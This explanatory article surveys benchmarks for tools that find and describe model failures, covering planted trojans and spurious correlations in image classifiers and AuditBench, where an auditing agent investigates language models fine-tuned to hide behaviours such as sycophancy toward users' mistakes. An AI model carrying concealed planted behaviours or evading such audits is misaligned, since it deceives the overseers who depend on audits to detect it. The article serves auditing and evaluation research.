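Sheshadri and colleagues then checked three of the retrained models more closely. On average, the models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance on instruction-following tests, but they sometimes invented facts, such as their own number of parameters, or went off topic. The researchers regard these problems as normal for narrow fine-tuning, and they note that the original Llama may have oddities of its own that agents could report.

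When descriptions are scored against the planted failures, a true finding about any other failure counts as wrong. Before the correction, an investigator who reported that the model writes the user's lines would have been marked wrong. The designs reduce this problem in different ways. SpotCheck's networks have almost no errors outside the blind spots, so Plumb and colleagues can count a group that matches no blind spot as a false discovery. They don't count false discoveries for COCO, where the networks may well have natural weaknesses. In AuditBench, an agent submits ten guesses, so a true but unplanted finding uses up only one of them, though ten guesses also make a lucky hit more likely.

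Another 1,603 of Eyuboglu and colleagues' settings use simulated models, which avoid the problem because their other errors are random. For photographs, these models are right 40% of the time inside the weak group and 75% outside it. Tools often scored higher on them than on trained networks. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest this is because trained networks probably have milder planted failures and further weak groups missing from the key. These two effects can't be separated in the published scores, so it's unclear how many correct answers the key rejects.

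### What the image benchmarks found

Domino's framework is the only image benchmark among these that scores the words a tool produces. For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues counted how often Domino's top-ranked phrase, out of thousands of candidates, was the group's name or a dictionary synonym.

| Cause of the failure | Name ranked first | Name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 34.7% | 57.4% |
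| Spurious attribute | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Mislabelled group | 39.0% | 48.7% |

The 35% in the paper's summary matches only the result for rare groups. The average across photograph settings, weighted by the number of each kind, is about 39%. For X-rays and brain recordings, the paper gives examples but no success rate. Domino ranked the right name first among thousands far more often than chance would, but this is a narrower task than writing a sentence. For ImageNet, the candidates were the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia, each in the phrase "a photo of …". Like GSCLIP, Domino could only return descriptions from its list, so it could not have produced "waterbirds at dusk".

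SpotCheck scores groups of images before anyone describes them. A tool discovers a blind spot if the groups it returns cover at least 80% of the blind spot's images, counting only groups with at least 80% of their own images in the blind spot. On COCO, Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 50%. They tested three existing tools and their own, PlaneSpot, which clusters images on a two-dimensional map.

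| Tool | Blind spots discovered, drawn images | Blind spots discovered, COCO photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% |

All four tools did much worse on photographs, even with the easier thresholds. Spotlight beat Domino on the drawings but lost to it on COCO. Plumb and colleagues attribute part of this reversal to Domino's use of CLIP, which was trained on images that resemble photographs more than coloured shapes. Anyone choosing a tool from the left-hand column alone might therefore choose badly. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) compared its method with PlaneSpot on a simpler version of SpotCheck with four variable features.

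In both columns, tools found a smaller share of the blind spots when a model had more of them, and most tools had more difficulty with narrow blind spots than with broad ones. Much of the failure on the drawings came from tools merging several blind spots into one group. Merged groups would be especially hard to describe, because no short phrase fits two unrelated blind spots. Plumb and colleagues point out that Domino's framework uses models with one planted failure, so its results may be too optimistic.

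For the trojan benchmark, Casper and colleagues showed 1,000 people the images that the tools had generated and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, participants were right 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with the output of all nine tools together. Accuracy differed greatly between the three types of trigger.

| Trigger | How often the trigger worked | Correct choices with all nine tools |
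|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | 35–73% |
| Style | 82–100% | 4–12% |
| Everyday object | 31–43% | 45–96% |

People identified the objects most often, even though these had the weakest effect on the network. The elephant skin texture triggered the failure every time, but only 4% of participants picked it. How badly a model fails is therefore a poor predictor of how easily a tool will expose the failure. Most of these tools produce pictures of distinct objects, so they show a fork better than a texture that covers the whole image. The survey may also have contributed, because it gave the object options as words and the others as pictures.

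Participants also chose the trigger from eight options, which is easier than looking at a distorted image and writing down "fork". The share who would have named the trigger unaided is therefore probably lower than 49%.

### AuditBench and the tool-to-agent gap

In AuditBench, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model. It can chat with the model and, in most configurations, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent reduces its findings to at most ten guesses, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares with the description of the planted behaviour. The run succeeds if at least one guess strongly implies that behaviour, and vague remarks don't count. Each agent configuration gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, or 896 runs in all.

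With chat alone, the default agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses an auxiliary model to write many text openings for the investigated model to continue, and returns the results in a batch. A tool that gave the agent summaries of earlier test conversations lowered success to 30.9%, and another that altered the investigated model's internal activations to make it more honest lowered it to 22.3%. Success also varied a lot with the behaviour. The default agent identified a bias towards animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17.

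Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a fixed set of a tool's outputs and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew the behaviour and judged whether each output would point an uninformed investigator towards it. Some tools did well on these tests without improving the agent's results, a discrepancy the paper calls the tool-to-agent gap.

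They found three causes in the transcripts. First, agents often neglected a useful tool. When they had the text-continuation tool without the auxiliary model, they didn't use it at all in two thirds of the runs. Second, other tools led agents into unproductive work. Agents that read the conversation summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Third, agents drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For example, one model becomes peppier as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and guessed wrong.

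The last cause is the most relevant to failure descriptions. A judge who knows the answer can see that a list of examples points to it, much as Casper and colleagues' participants could recognize a fork among eight options, but an investigator without the answer has to think of it first. Checking whether a tool's output contains evidence therefore tests an easier task than scoring the description someone writes using the tool. The size of the gap depends on the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent might use the same tools better, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect.

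### Are planted failures like natural ones?

Planting a failure gives the evaluator an answer key, a known cause and as many repetitions as they can run. How well results on planted failures predict performance on natural ones depends on how similar the two are, and there are reasons to think they could differ in either direction.

Planted failures may be too easy to find. Casper and colleagues warn that implanting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, so finding one may be much easier than ordinary debugging. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. In Domino's framework, simply grouping images by true and predicted label (putting all landbirds mistaken for waterbirds together, for example) did better than Domino's own clustering on photographs with a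 planted spurious attribute. When the planted correlation is strong, an investigator may need little more than a list of the errors.

Planted failures may also be stranger than natural ones. A developer who knows how classifiers work could guess that a bird model relies on water, but nobody would guess that a model labels images of forks as cicadas. A tool that draws on general knowledge of common weaknesses gets no benefit from it on such a benchmark, though it might on a real model. SpotCheck also combines five to seven features in each failure, and few natural failures would need a description that long.

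AuditBench provides the best evidence on how the method of planting a behaviour affects agents' success, because it plants the same 14 behaviours with every training method. Averaged over all tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained first on documents and then to imitate evasive answers, compared with 22.2% on models trained first on conversations and then with KTO.

The contrast is sharper for the best tool, which scored 86.6% on document-trained models with imitation and 82.6% on those with KTO. Its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on the conversation-trained models. If Sheshadri and colleagues had planted behaviours only through documents, this tool would have seemed close to solving the problem. On the hardest quarter of the benchmark, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve lowered the score.

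The image benchmarks show the same pattern. On Eyuboglu and colleagues' simulated models, representing photographs with CLIP gave results 9 points better than BiT, an image model that learned without text, but there was no difference on trained networks. A benchmark with only simulated models would have shown an advantage for CLIP that doesn't appear on the more realistic trained networks.

A success rate on planted failures thus depends on both the tool and the planting method, and it shouldn't be read as the share of natural failures that the tool would find. Nobody knows which training method best reproduces how failures arise naturally, and Plumb and colleagues leave open whether false labels produce the same kind of blind spot as ordinary training. Benchmarks can address this by planting each failure in several ways and reporting the results separately. Leading under every method is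 much stronger evidence that a tool works than a high average, which can come almost entirely from the easy half of the planted failures.

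## Using datasets with documented spurious attributes

Evaluators can also use a dataset in which other researchers have documented a spurious attribute. They train an ordinary classifier on it, run a description tool on the classifier's errors, and check whether the tool describes the images that break the usual pairing of attribute and label. This is less work than planting a failure, and some of the correlations arose without anyone designing them. But the documentation is an incomplete reference for scoring, because it records one attribute that the classifier may have learned to use and omits other possible failures.

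### Four datasets and their answers

| Dataset and task | Spurious attribute | Strength of the link | A correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | Background | 95% | "waterbirds on land" or "landbirds over water" |
| CelebA: blond or not blond | Gender | 98% of men are not blond | "blond men" |
| NICO++: six classes of object | Setting | 75%, 90% or 95% | "birds in water", if most birds are on grass |
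| ImageNet: 1,000 classes | Differs by class | About 75% of leatherback turtles are on a beach | "leatherback turtles underwater" |

The figures for the first three datasets come from *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023). Waterbirds needed no labelling because its builders chose every background. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits labelled for about 40 attributes. Its correlation between hair colour and gender was not designed, but it can be found by counting the labels. Papers describe the strength of this correlation differently. *FACTS* gives the share of men who are not blond, while *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) reports that 94% of the images labelled blond show women.

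NICO++ contains photographs of objects in named settings. Yenamandra and colleagues used six classes and six settings (grass, water, rock, autumn, outdoor and dim lighting) and sampled the images so that each setting mostly appeared with one class. This let them choose how strongly class and setting were linked, and it gave each class five failing groups, one for each setting it rarely appeared in.

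The ImageNet collection, Salient ImageNet, was built from a network's internal features instead of from counts. People looked at a few images that strongly activated each feature and marked which features were spurious. Software then extended their judgments to the remaining images. The turtle figure in the table comes instead from *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025), which found that only 15% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are underwater.

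A correct description names the images on which the shortcut fails, not the shortcut itself. A hair-colour classifier that associates blond hair with women will make mistakes on blond men, so the right keyword is "man", not "woman". The correct description also depends on the task, so naming the dataset isn't enough to determine it. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists hair colour as CelebA's known bias, while other papers use the same portraits to predict age. Some datasets have an obvious correlation but no correct descriptions to score against. *Say My Name* (2024) includes BAR, a set of action photographs in which each action has a typical setting, but BAR has no labels for the groups that break this pattern.

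### Scoring B2T, FACTS and PRIME

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, compared words directly with the documented groups. Their tool, B2T (Bias-to-Text), captions every image of a class that the classifier got wrong and extracts up to 20 common keywords. It then uses CLIP to score each keyword:

CLIP score = average similarity to the misclassified images − average similarity to the correctly classified images.

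A positive score means the keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. Kim and colleagues also reported the classifier's accuracy on images that match each keyword. The table shows some of their 2023 results.

| Class and its accuracy | Keyword | CLIP score | Accuracy on matching images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond, 86.0% | man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
| Blond, 86.0% | player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
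| Blond, 86.0% | actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |
| Waterbird, 75.6% | forest | 2.12 | 61.5% |
| Waterbird, 75.6% | branch | 1.20 | 35.7% |
| Landbird, 89.9% | ocean | 3.41 | 44.4% |
| Landbird, 89.9% | species in flight | −0.92 | 44.4% |

The top keyword for each class ("man", "forest" and "ocean") agrees with the documented spurious attribute. For lower-ranked keywords, accuracy and CLIP score can disagree. The classifier did equally badly on landbirds matching "ocean" and "species in flight", but "species in flight" has a negative CLIP score. Some of these groups may be tiny, since an accuracy of 44.4% could mean four correct images out of nine.

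Kim and colleagues defend the CLIP score by reporting its correlation of −0.95 with a measure of accuracy for the waterbird keywords. However, that measure also ranks the images by their CLIP similarity to the keyword. Both therefore measure how well the same similarities separate errors from correct answers, and they would agree even if CLIP matched the keyword to the wrong images.

FACTS, the tool by Yenamandra and colleagues, returns groups of images. It trains a classifier under a strong complexity penalty, which makes the classifier rely more on the spurious attribute, and then clusters the images in each class. The score is Eyuboglu and colleagues' Precision@10, the fraction of a returned group's ten top-ranked images that belong to a documented group. It is computed for the returned group that best matches each documented group, then averaged over the documented groups.

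In 2023, FACTS and Domino both had a Precision@10 of 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. On NICO++, FACTS scored between 0.56 and 0.62 and Domino between 0.24 and 0.27. Precision@10 doesn't assess the words used to describe a group. FACTS names groups, such as "birds: sunset", using frequent words in captions, and the paper presents these names only as examples. The metric also doesn't penalize useless groups, even if they are most of the 36 that FACTS forms per class.

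*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) describes images in words before looking for failures. A tagging model lists what each image contains, and PRIME then searches for groups of images sharing a combination of up to four tags on which the classifier does much worse than on the class as a whole. It keeps a tag only if removing it would make the group noticeably easier to classify. On Waterbirds, the classifier's accuracy was 87.4% on all landbirds but 62.5% on those tagged "black" and "sea", and 33.0% on all waterbirds but 10.5% on those tagged "wood".

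They then tested the descriptions on images that PRIME had not used. For Waterbirds descriptions with three tags, accuracy fell by an average of 23.4 points on images matching all three tags, 14.4 points on images matching two and 7.2 points on images matching one. The extra tags therefore describe something real about the errors, but they would earn no credit under an answer key that lists only "land" and "water".

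Rezaei and colleagues also measured how well each description fits the images in its group, again using a model like CLIP. They computed the average similarity between the description and those images, the spread of the similarities, and how reliably the description scores higher on those images than on others of the same class. PRIME beat Domino on all three measures, even though Domino picks its phrases by maximizing similarity. None of these measures involves the classifier's accuracy, so a phrase that perfectly describes a group of easy images would score just as well.

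By 2025, Waterbirds and CelebA could no longer separate the better tools. Choi and Lim published these Precision@10 scores:

| Tool | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (75%) | NICO++ (90%) | NICO++ (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 87% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 55% | 60.8% | 61% |
| ViG-Bias | 100% | 100% | 60% | 66.7% | 65% |
| ConceptScope | 100% | 100% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 74% |

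FACTS scores 100% on CelebA here but 90% in its own paper, so a ten-point difference on that dataset may mean little. Methods still differ clearly on NICO++, but researchers continue to use the two older datasets. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) tests a bias-identification method on both and notes that CelebA's test images include only 180 blond men.

### True descriptions outside the key

The Waterbirds key contains only backgrounds, so a tool that reports "landbirds in flight" would count as wrong, even though B2T's classifier was right on only 44.4% of the matching images. Flying landbirds may be harder to recognize, or the captioning model may write "in flight" for images with open sky or sea behind the bird, which would make the background responsible after all. An evaluator could test this by comparing flying landbirds over land with flying landbirds over water. If the classifier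 also fails on the ones over land, the key is missing a failure.

PRIME's results on CelebA raise the same problem. Rezaei and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to associate youth with women and age with men, so the expected answer is "young men". The classifier's accuracy was 80% on young people overall but 36.1% on those tagged "man" and "sunglasses". PRIME generally keeps a pair of tags only if removing either one raises accuracy by at least ten points, so the classifier should make errors more often on young men in sunglasses than on young men in general. A strict judge would mark "young men in sunglasses" as too narrow, although "in sunglasses" is the part that adds new information.

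Counting correlations in the training data can't produce a complete answer key either, because a model's predictions can depend on attributes that are absent from that data. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) describes a classifier of drawn shapes that was trained without any pink examples. Pink still raised its predicted probability of "square" by 0.1.

It's hard to estimate how much the existing keys leave out. Using ConceptScope, Choi and Lim found an average of 2.45 biases per class in datasets without a key, such as mannequins in pictures of necklaces. If all of these were real failures, a key with one attribute per class would list about two in five. But ConceptScope counts any non-essential concept as a bias if it is at least one standard deviation stronger than average for the class. Most classes probably have a concept above that threshold, whether or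 not a classifier uses it.

Researchers don't always agree on which failing groups belong in the answer key. Yenamandra and colleagues count blond men as CelebA's only failing group. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) also includes women who are not blond among the cases where gender misleads the model. Listing only blond men looks adequate for the classifier that Kim and colleagues examined, since its accuracy for each not-blond keyword was no more than four points below the class accuracy of 97.2%, but another classifier might need both groups in the key.

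An unmatched description can also reveal labelling errors. In ImageNet, B2T returned "bee" as a keyword for images labelled "fly" but classified as "bee". Some of these images did show bees, so their labels were wrong.

### Whether the model relies on the attribute

ConceptScope scored 100% on Waterbirds without examining a classifier's errors. It finds concepts that often occur with a class in the training images, then retrieves test images in which those concepts appear with a different class. This is a legitimate way to audit a dataset, but it shows that a method can score perfectly on Waterbirds without any information about how a particular model fails.

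Models trained on the same images can have very different error rates. The Waterbirds classifier that Kim and colleagues tested classified 75.6% of waterbirds correctly, while the one that Rezaei and colleagues trained classified 33.0% correctly. The second was a smaller network trained for 20 epochs, and the standard recipe for the first uses 300. Training designed to protect the worst-performing group can remove a documented failure. When Kim and colleagues ran B2T on a CelebA classifier trained this way, B2T no longer listed "man" among the keywords for blond people. If the classifier no longer fails on blond men, B2T was right to omit the word, but an evaluator using CelebA's usual answer key would record a miss.

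A model may also never learn a suspected bias. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* measures how much each attribute changes a model's prediction. "Ocean" raised the predicted probability of a waterbird by about 0.3, but no attribute had a significant effect on a classifier trained on the face dataset FairFace.

The evaluator therefore has to measure how much the model relies on the spurious attribute before scoring any descriptions. As with planted failures, a documented failure should stay in the answer key only if the model's accuracy on held-out images of the class drops by at least a set margin when the usual attribute is missing.

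As on Waterbirds, training accuracy would not reveal the failure. On NICO++ with a 95% link, a standard network's training accuracy differed by only 0.001 between images that followed the pattern and images that broke it. On validation images, Yenamandra and colleagues found a clear gap that widened as the link grew stronger. Another reason FACTS needs the same check is that it searches for groups using a classifier trained to exaggerate the shortcut, and the user's own classifier may not fail on those groups.

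Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable alternative. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* prompted large vision-language models to explain their answers step by step. On Waterbirds, every model's explanations often stated that it had used the environment. On CelebA, no model's explanations stated that it had used gender to predict hair colour, although many models' explanations mentioned gender.

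*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) finds that published results on benchmarks of methods that remove spurious correlations often disagree. It requires that models trained in the ordinary way fail on a benchmark, and that the benchmark separate good methods from bad ones. Waterbirds and CelebA no longer separate the leading tools in the Precision@10 comparison.

### Answers that need no data

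Waterbirds appears in hundreds of papers, which usually explain in one sentence how classifiers fail on it. A language model trained on some of these papers could answer "waterbirds on land" after seeing only the class names. It might also guess this answer without having seen the papers, because anyone asked where a classifier might fail on waterbirds would probably suggest dry land.

Chegini and Feizi (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Model Failures through Few-shot CLIP-aided Diffusion Generation*, built a tool on this kind of general knowledge. They prompted ChatGPT for uncommon backgrounds for each class and got deserts and rainforests for sea lions, and jungle canopies and caves for Siberian huskies. They used CLIP to match the classifier's errors to these backgrounds only afterwards. The method makes sense for finding candidates, but if a benchmark accepted the initial list as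 correct descriptions, its scores would measure ChatGPT's prior knowledge.

A no-data baseline would show how serious the problem is. The evaluator takes a language model, ideally the one that writes the tool's descriptions, and gives it the task and class names but no images, captions or errors. The model writes as many descriptions as the tool returns, and the same judge scores both lists. A second run adds the dataset's name. If the score rises, the model has probably memorized the published answer. A third run supplies real captions but shuffles which ones are labeled as errors, so the model gets the dataset's vocabulary but no information about where the classifier fails.

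The evaluations of B2T, FACTS, PRIME and ConceptScope compare tools with each other but not with this baseline. That matters less for Precision@10, since nobody can pick the right ten images without looking at them. It could matter a lot when scoring words, even on NICO++, where each class has five settings in which the classifier should fail and one in which it should do well. Someone who knew the six settings and named one at random would be right five times in six. Naming all six would cover every failure with one mistake, which only a tool that uses the data could reliably avoid.

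*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, October 2026) found predictable answers in benchmarks about failures of AI agents rather than image classifiers. In these benchmarks, a language model reads the log of an agent's run and has to identify the step or the agent that caused the failure. Doing this well should require comparing steps with one another. Yet on one set of 311 runs, a simple word-based classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step every time, while GPT-4.1, reading whole runs, found it in 58.8% of runs. The benchmark's builders had inserted the errors artificially, and this left recognizable traces in the text.

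On another benchmark, where the answer is a set of faulty agents, blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only exactly correct sets counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. Naming all six settings on NICO++ would exploit a partial-credit measure in the same way.

Xu and Gao also recommend reporting residual accuracy, which is the accuracy on cases that the restricted baseline gets wrong. Suppose a no-data baseline names the right attribute in 14 of 20 test cases, and two tools each get 15 right. The first tool gets the same 14 and one of the other six, for a residual accuracy of 17%, so it may be doing little more than guessing. The second gets ten of the 14 and five of the other six, for a residual accuracy of 83%, which suggests that it learns something from the images.

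### Repairing the answer key

For CelebA, an evaluator can extend the key using the dataset's existing labels. They can compute the classifier's accuracy for each of the roughly 40 attributes within each class and add every group with a large enough gap on held-out images. For datasets with fewer labels, a tagging model like PRIME's can supply more, though people should check a sample. Rezaei and colleagues warn that a tag such as "white" may refer to the background instead of the animal.

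Kim and colleagues suggest that the official labels may contain errors too. Their evidence is that training with B2T's inferred groups gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than training with the official ones, 90.4% against 90.0% on CelebA and 90.7% against 89.9% on Waterbirds. Those differences are within the reported variation between runs, so they support the suggestion only weakly.

Evaluators can introduce new correlations so that a model can't identify the failures by recalling published results or relying on common sense. For example, an evaluator could rebuild Waterbirds with most waterbirds on land and most landbirds over water. The failures would then be waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and a model that repeated the well-known answer for the original dataset would name the wrong groups. With NICO++, the evaluator can pair classes and settings at random and keep the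 pairings secret until all descriptions have been submitted. *Let Samples Speak* reports a simpler variation on CelebA, in which the attribute and the label swap roles. For each new version, the evaluator needs to train a new classifier and check that it relies on the spurious attribute.

People still have to review the descriptions that match nothing in the key. Reviewers who don't know which tool wrote a description can check the images it fits and the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples. They then decide whether the description is false, restates a documented failure, exposes a labelling error or identifies a new failure. If there are too many to read, reviewers can estimate the results from a random sample of each tool's descriptions. Evaluators should add any new failure to the key and rescore every tool, so that the tool whose output reviewers read first gains no advantage. They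 should publish the scores from before and after the review, since the difference shows how much of a tool's apparent error rate came from gaps in the key.

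## Deciding whether a description matches the reference

A tool rarely returns the exact words of the reference. If the reference is "waterbirds on land" and the tool returns "birds in forests", the evaluator has to decide whether that is right, partly right or wrong. They can compare the words, ask a language model for a verdict, score the parts of each description separately, or compare the images that each description fits. Depending on the method, "birds in forests" can earn anything from no credit to full credit, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

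The problem mostly disappears if the tool chooses its descriptions from a fixed list, because the evaluator can work out in advance which sentences on the list are correct. Csurka and colleagues took this approach in 2024. Such a tool can't describe a failure that isn't on its list, so *NEMO*, a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, scores free-form explanations instead.

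### Comparing words

The oldest automatic measures count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and BLEU-4 counts matching runs of up to four words. They work poorly on short descriptions, where one word can reverse the meaning. "Waterbirds photographed on water" shares three of its four words with the reference "waterbirds photographed on land", but it describes images that the classifier handles well. "Seabirds standing on grass" is much closer in meaning to the reference but shares only "on" with it.

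Embedding measures compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words, so they can give credit for "seabirds" where the reference has "waterbirds". One of them, BERTScore, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. These measures can still score opposites too highly, because words like "land" and "water" appear in similar sentences and tend to get similar numbers.

Dunlap and colleagues measured how well such scores agree with people's scores. They took 200 differences proposed for their search-engine image pairs, had four annotators score each one against the reference, and computed the Pearson correlation between each automatic score and the annotators' average. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

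| Automatic score (2023) | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B as judge | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.80 |

BLEU-4 probably came last because a five-word phrase contains only two runs of four words. Newer embedding models may do better than BERTScore, but Dunlap and colleagues considered GPT-4 the only reliable one of the seven options.

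A measure that takes little compute can still be useful alongside a judge, because their disagreements often have something in common. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (Conti, 2025) combined several metrics to sort the mistakes of 13 models that named images in free text. One kind of mistake was an answer at the wrong level of detail, such as "dog" for a pug. Failure descriptions often have the wrong level of detail too.

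### Asking a language model for a verdict

To score VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues gave GPT-4 the descriptions of both image sets along with the proposed difference. GPT-4 answered 2, 1 or 0, which they converted to 1, 0.5 or 0. A proposal gets the middle score if it is truer of set A than of set B but broader or narrower than the best answer. Suppose set A shows dogs in the snow and set B shows dogs next to cats. "Dogs in winter time" gets full credit, while "animals in the snow" and "golden retrievers on a ski slope" get half.

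The judge needs the description of set B to decide which broader answers deserve credit. If set B showed cats in the snow, "animals in the snow" would fit both sets equally well and should score 0. An evaluator of failure descriptions can give the judge the same information by describing what the model gets right, such as waterbirds over water.

The rule doesn't cover every case, however. "Birds in forests" is neither broader nor narrower than "waterbirds on land", because it includes landbirds but excludes waterbirds on lawns. A judge could plausibly give half credit, but could also defend 0.

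The correlation of 0.80 shows that GPT-4 ranks proposals much as people do, but not whether its scores are too high. If every score were 0.2 too high, the correlation would be the same and every system's average would be inflated by 0.2. The evaluator therefore also needs to compare GPT-4's average score with the annotators' average. None of the 200 proposals came from the 37 pairs that differ mainly in style or setting, so they can't be used to check GPT-4's scoring on those pairs.

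Half credit makes averages harder to interpret. Dunlap and colleagues write that VisDiff identifies 61% of the hard differences with its first answer, but 0.61 is an average score. If every answer earned at least half credit, only 22% would need to be full matches (0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.61). The share of full matches could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Reporting how many answers received each verdict would remove the ambiguity.

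For SynD5, Zhong and colleagues had Claude v1.3 label each answer as equivalent, similar or irrelevant to the reference. They counted only equivalent answers as correct and gave no half credit for similar ones. Their prompt included six worked examples. In one, "German" and "Deutsch" are equivalent. In another, "the relation between political figures" is only similar to "international diplomacy", and in a third, Korean is irrelevant to Japanese.

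They then repeated the scoring with a different judge, and again with the original judge but counting similar answers as correct. The table shows the results for GPT-4 with and without the goal and the validator, and for text-davinci-003 with both.

| System (2023) | Claude v1.3, equivalent only | text-davinci-003, equivalent only | Claude v1.3, similar also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, goal and validator | 27% | 23% | 53% |
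| GPT-4, validator only | 15% | 9% | 43% |
| GPT-4, goal only | 8% | 6% | 24% |
| GPT-4, neither | 5% | 2% | 24% |
| text-davinci-003, goal and validator | 12% | 6% | 46% |

GPT-4 with the goal and validator scores highest under both scoring rules, but the size of its lead depends on the rule. Under the original rule, it scores more than twice as high as text-davinci-003 with the goal and validator. When similar answers also count, it leads by only 53% to 46%, apparently because the weaker model often found the right general area but didn't describe it precisely enough. Under this second rule, knowing the goal also no longer improves GPT-4's score when there is no validator, so one of the benchmark's original findings no longer holds.

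Changing the judge model tests whether a conclusion depends on one model's tendencies. It can't show that either judge is right, since both may make the same mistakes. To check that a judge is right, the evaluator needs human verdicts like those Dunlap and colleagues collected.

### Naming the cause of a single error

*NEMO* evaluates explanations of individual errors. When a classifier mislabels an image, a tool writes an explanation, and an LLM judge scores whether the explanation describes the failure factor, which is the cause of the error. A criterion like this needs a rule about extra claims, because an explanation that lists blur, dim light and a cluttered background as causes mentions the factor if any one of them is responsible, but the user still doesn't know which.

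*NEMO* also introduces SciTX, a tool that has to give a single cause for each failure. It compares the misclassified image with contrasting ones, lists possible causes, and tests each by changing the image. It then reports the cause whose change moves the prediction furthest towards the correct class. SciTX outperformed the other methods on the benchmark, and AI practitioners in a separate study also ranked it first. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement on individual explanations, because a judge that accepted many wrong explanations from every method could still rank the best method first.

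Matching is easier when there are only a few possible causes. Most people would agree that "the picture is grainy" refers to noise, but they could easily disagree about whether "birds in forests" matches a reference. *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals* (2025) considered causes including noise, pixelation, brightness and contrast, and checked by hand whether a language model had named the right one. The language model was right about a third of the time when it was also given a version of the image that the vision model could handle.

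Nobody knows the cause of most natural errors, so there is no reference to match a description against. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) makes this point about language models and tests explanations by whether they help predict how a model will respond to related prompts.

### Scoring the parts separately

A single verdict doesn't show which part of a description was wrong. *DiscoveryBench* (2024), a benchmark in which AI agents draw conclusions from scientific datasets, splits each conclusion into simpler statements. It then divides each statement into a context (where the statement applies), variables (the quantities involved), and a relation (how the variables are connected). GPT-4 splits both the agent's answer and the reference this way, and pairs statements whose contexts it classifies as equivalent.

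Some of the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision P (the share of the answer's items that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's items that are in the answer):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The Hypothesis Matching Score is then

HMS = ctx_F1 × (1/|M|) × Σ (var_F1 × rel_acc)

Here M is the set of paired statements, and the sum runs over its |M| pairs. The context score, ctx_F1, measures how well the two lists of contexts agree, and var_F1 measures how well the variables in one pair agree. The relation score, rel_acc, is 100 if the relation matches the reference, 50 if it is broader but includes the reference, and 0 otherwise.

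Suppose the reference states that a product's popularity rises in proportion to age among men under 20 and falls with age among men over 40. An agent answers that popularity is related to age among men under 20. The answer has one of the two contexts and no wrong ones, so ctx_F1 is 0.67. If the reference variables are gender, age and popularity, and GPT-4 finds only age and popularity in the answer, var_F1 is 0.80. "Related to" is broader than "in proportion to", so the relation scores 50 out of 100. The overall score is 0.67 × 0.80 × 50, or about 27 out of 100. Because the three parts are multiplied, an answer that is partly right on each scores much lower overall than on any one part.

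The formula doesn't transfer well to failure descriptions. In "the classifier is less accurate on waterbirds on land", the context is the whole group, "waterbirds on land". The variable (accuracy) and the relation (lower) are the same in every failure description, so the score depends entirely on whether the judge considers the described group equivalent to the reference group, and "birds in forests" would get 0.

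A more useful adaptation scores each part of the group separately. "Waterbirds on land" combines a kind of bird with a setting. The description "birds in forests" is too broad about the bird and too narrow about the setting, so it would earn half credit for each under VisDiff's rule. Developers can learn more from these two scores than from a single 0.5 because they show which part of the description to correct.

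The input may already reveal parts of the description. If a tool receives only misclassified waterbirds, it doesn't have to discover that the failure concerns waterbirds, so only the setting should count toward its score. *DiscoveryBench* has the same difficulty, because each question states two of the three parts and leaves out the third. For example, one question asks how socioeconomic status affects college completion for women compared with men, so the tool only has to find the relation.

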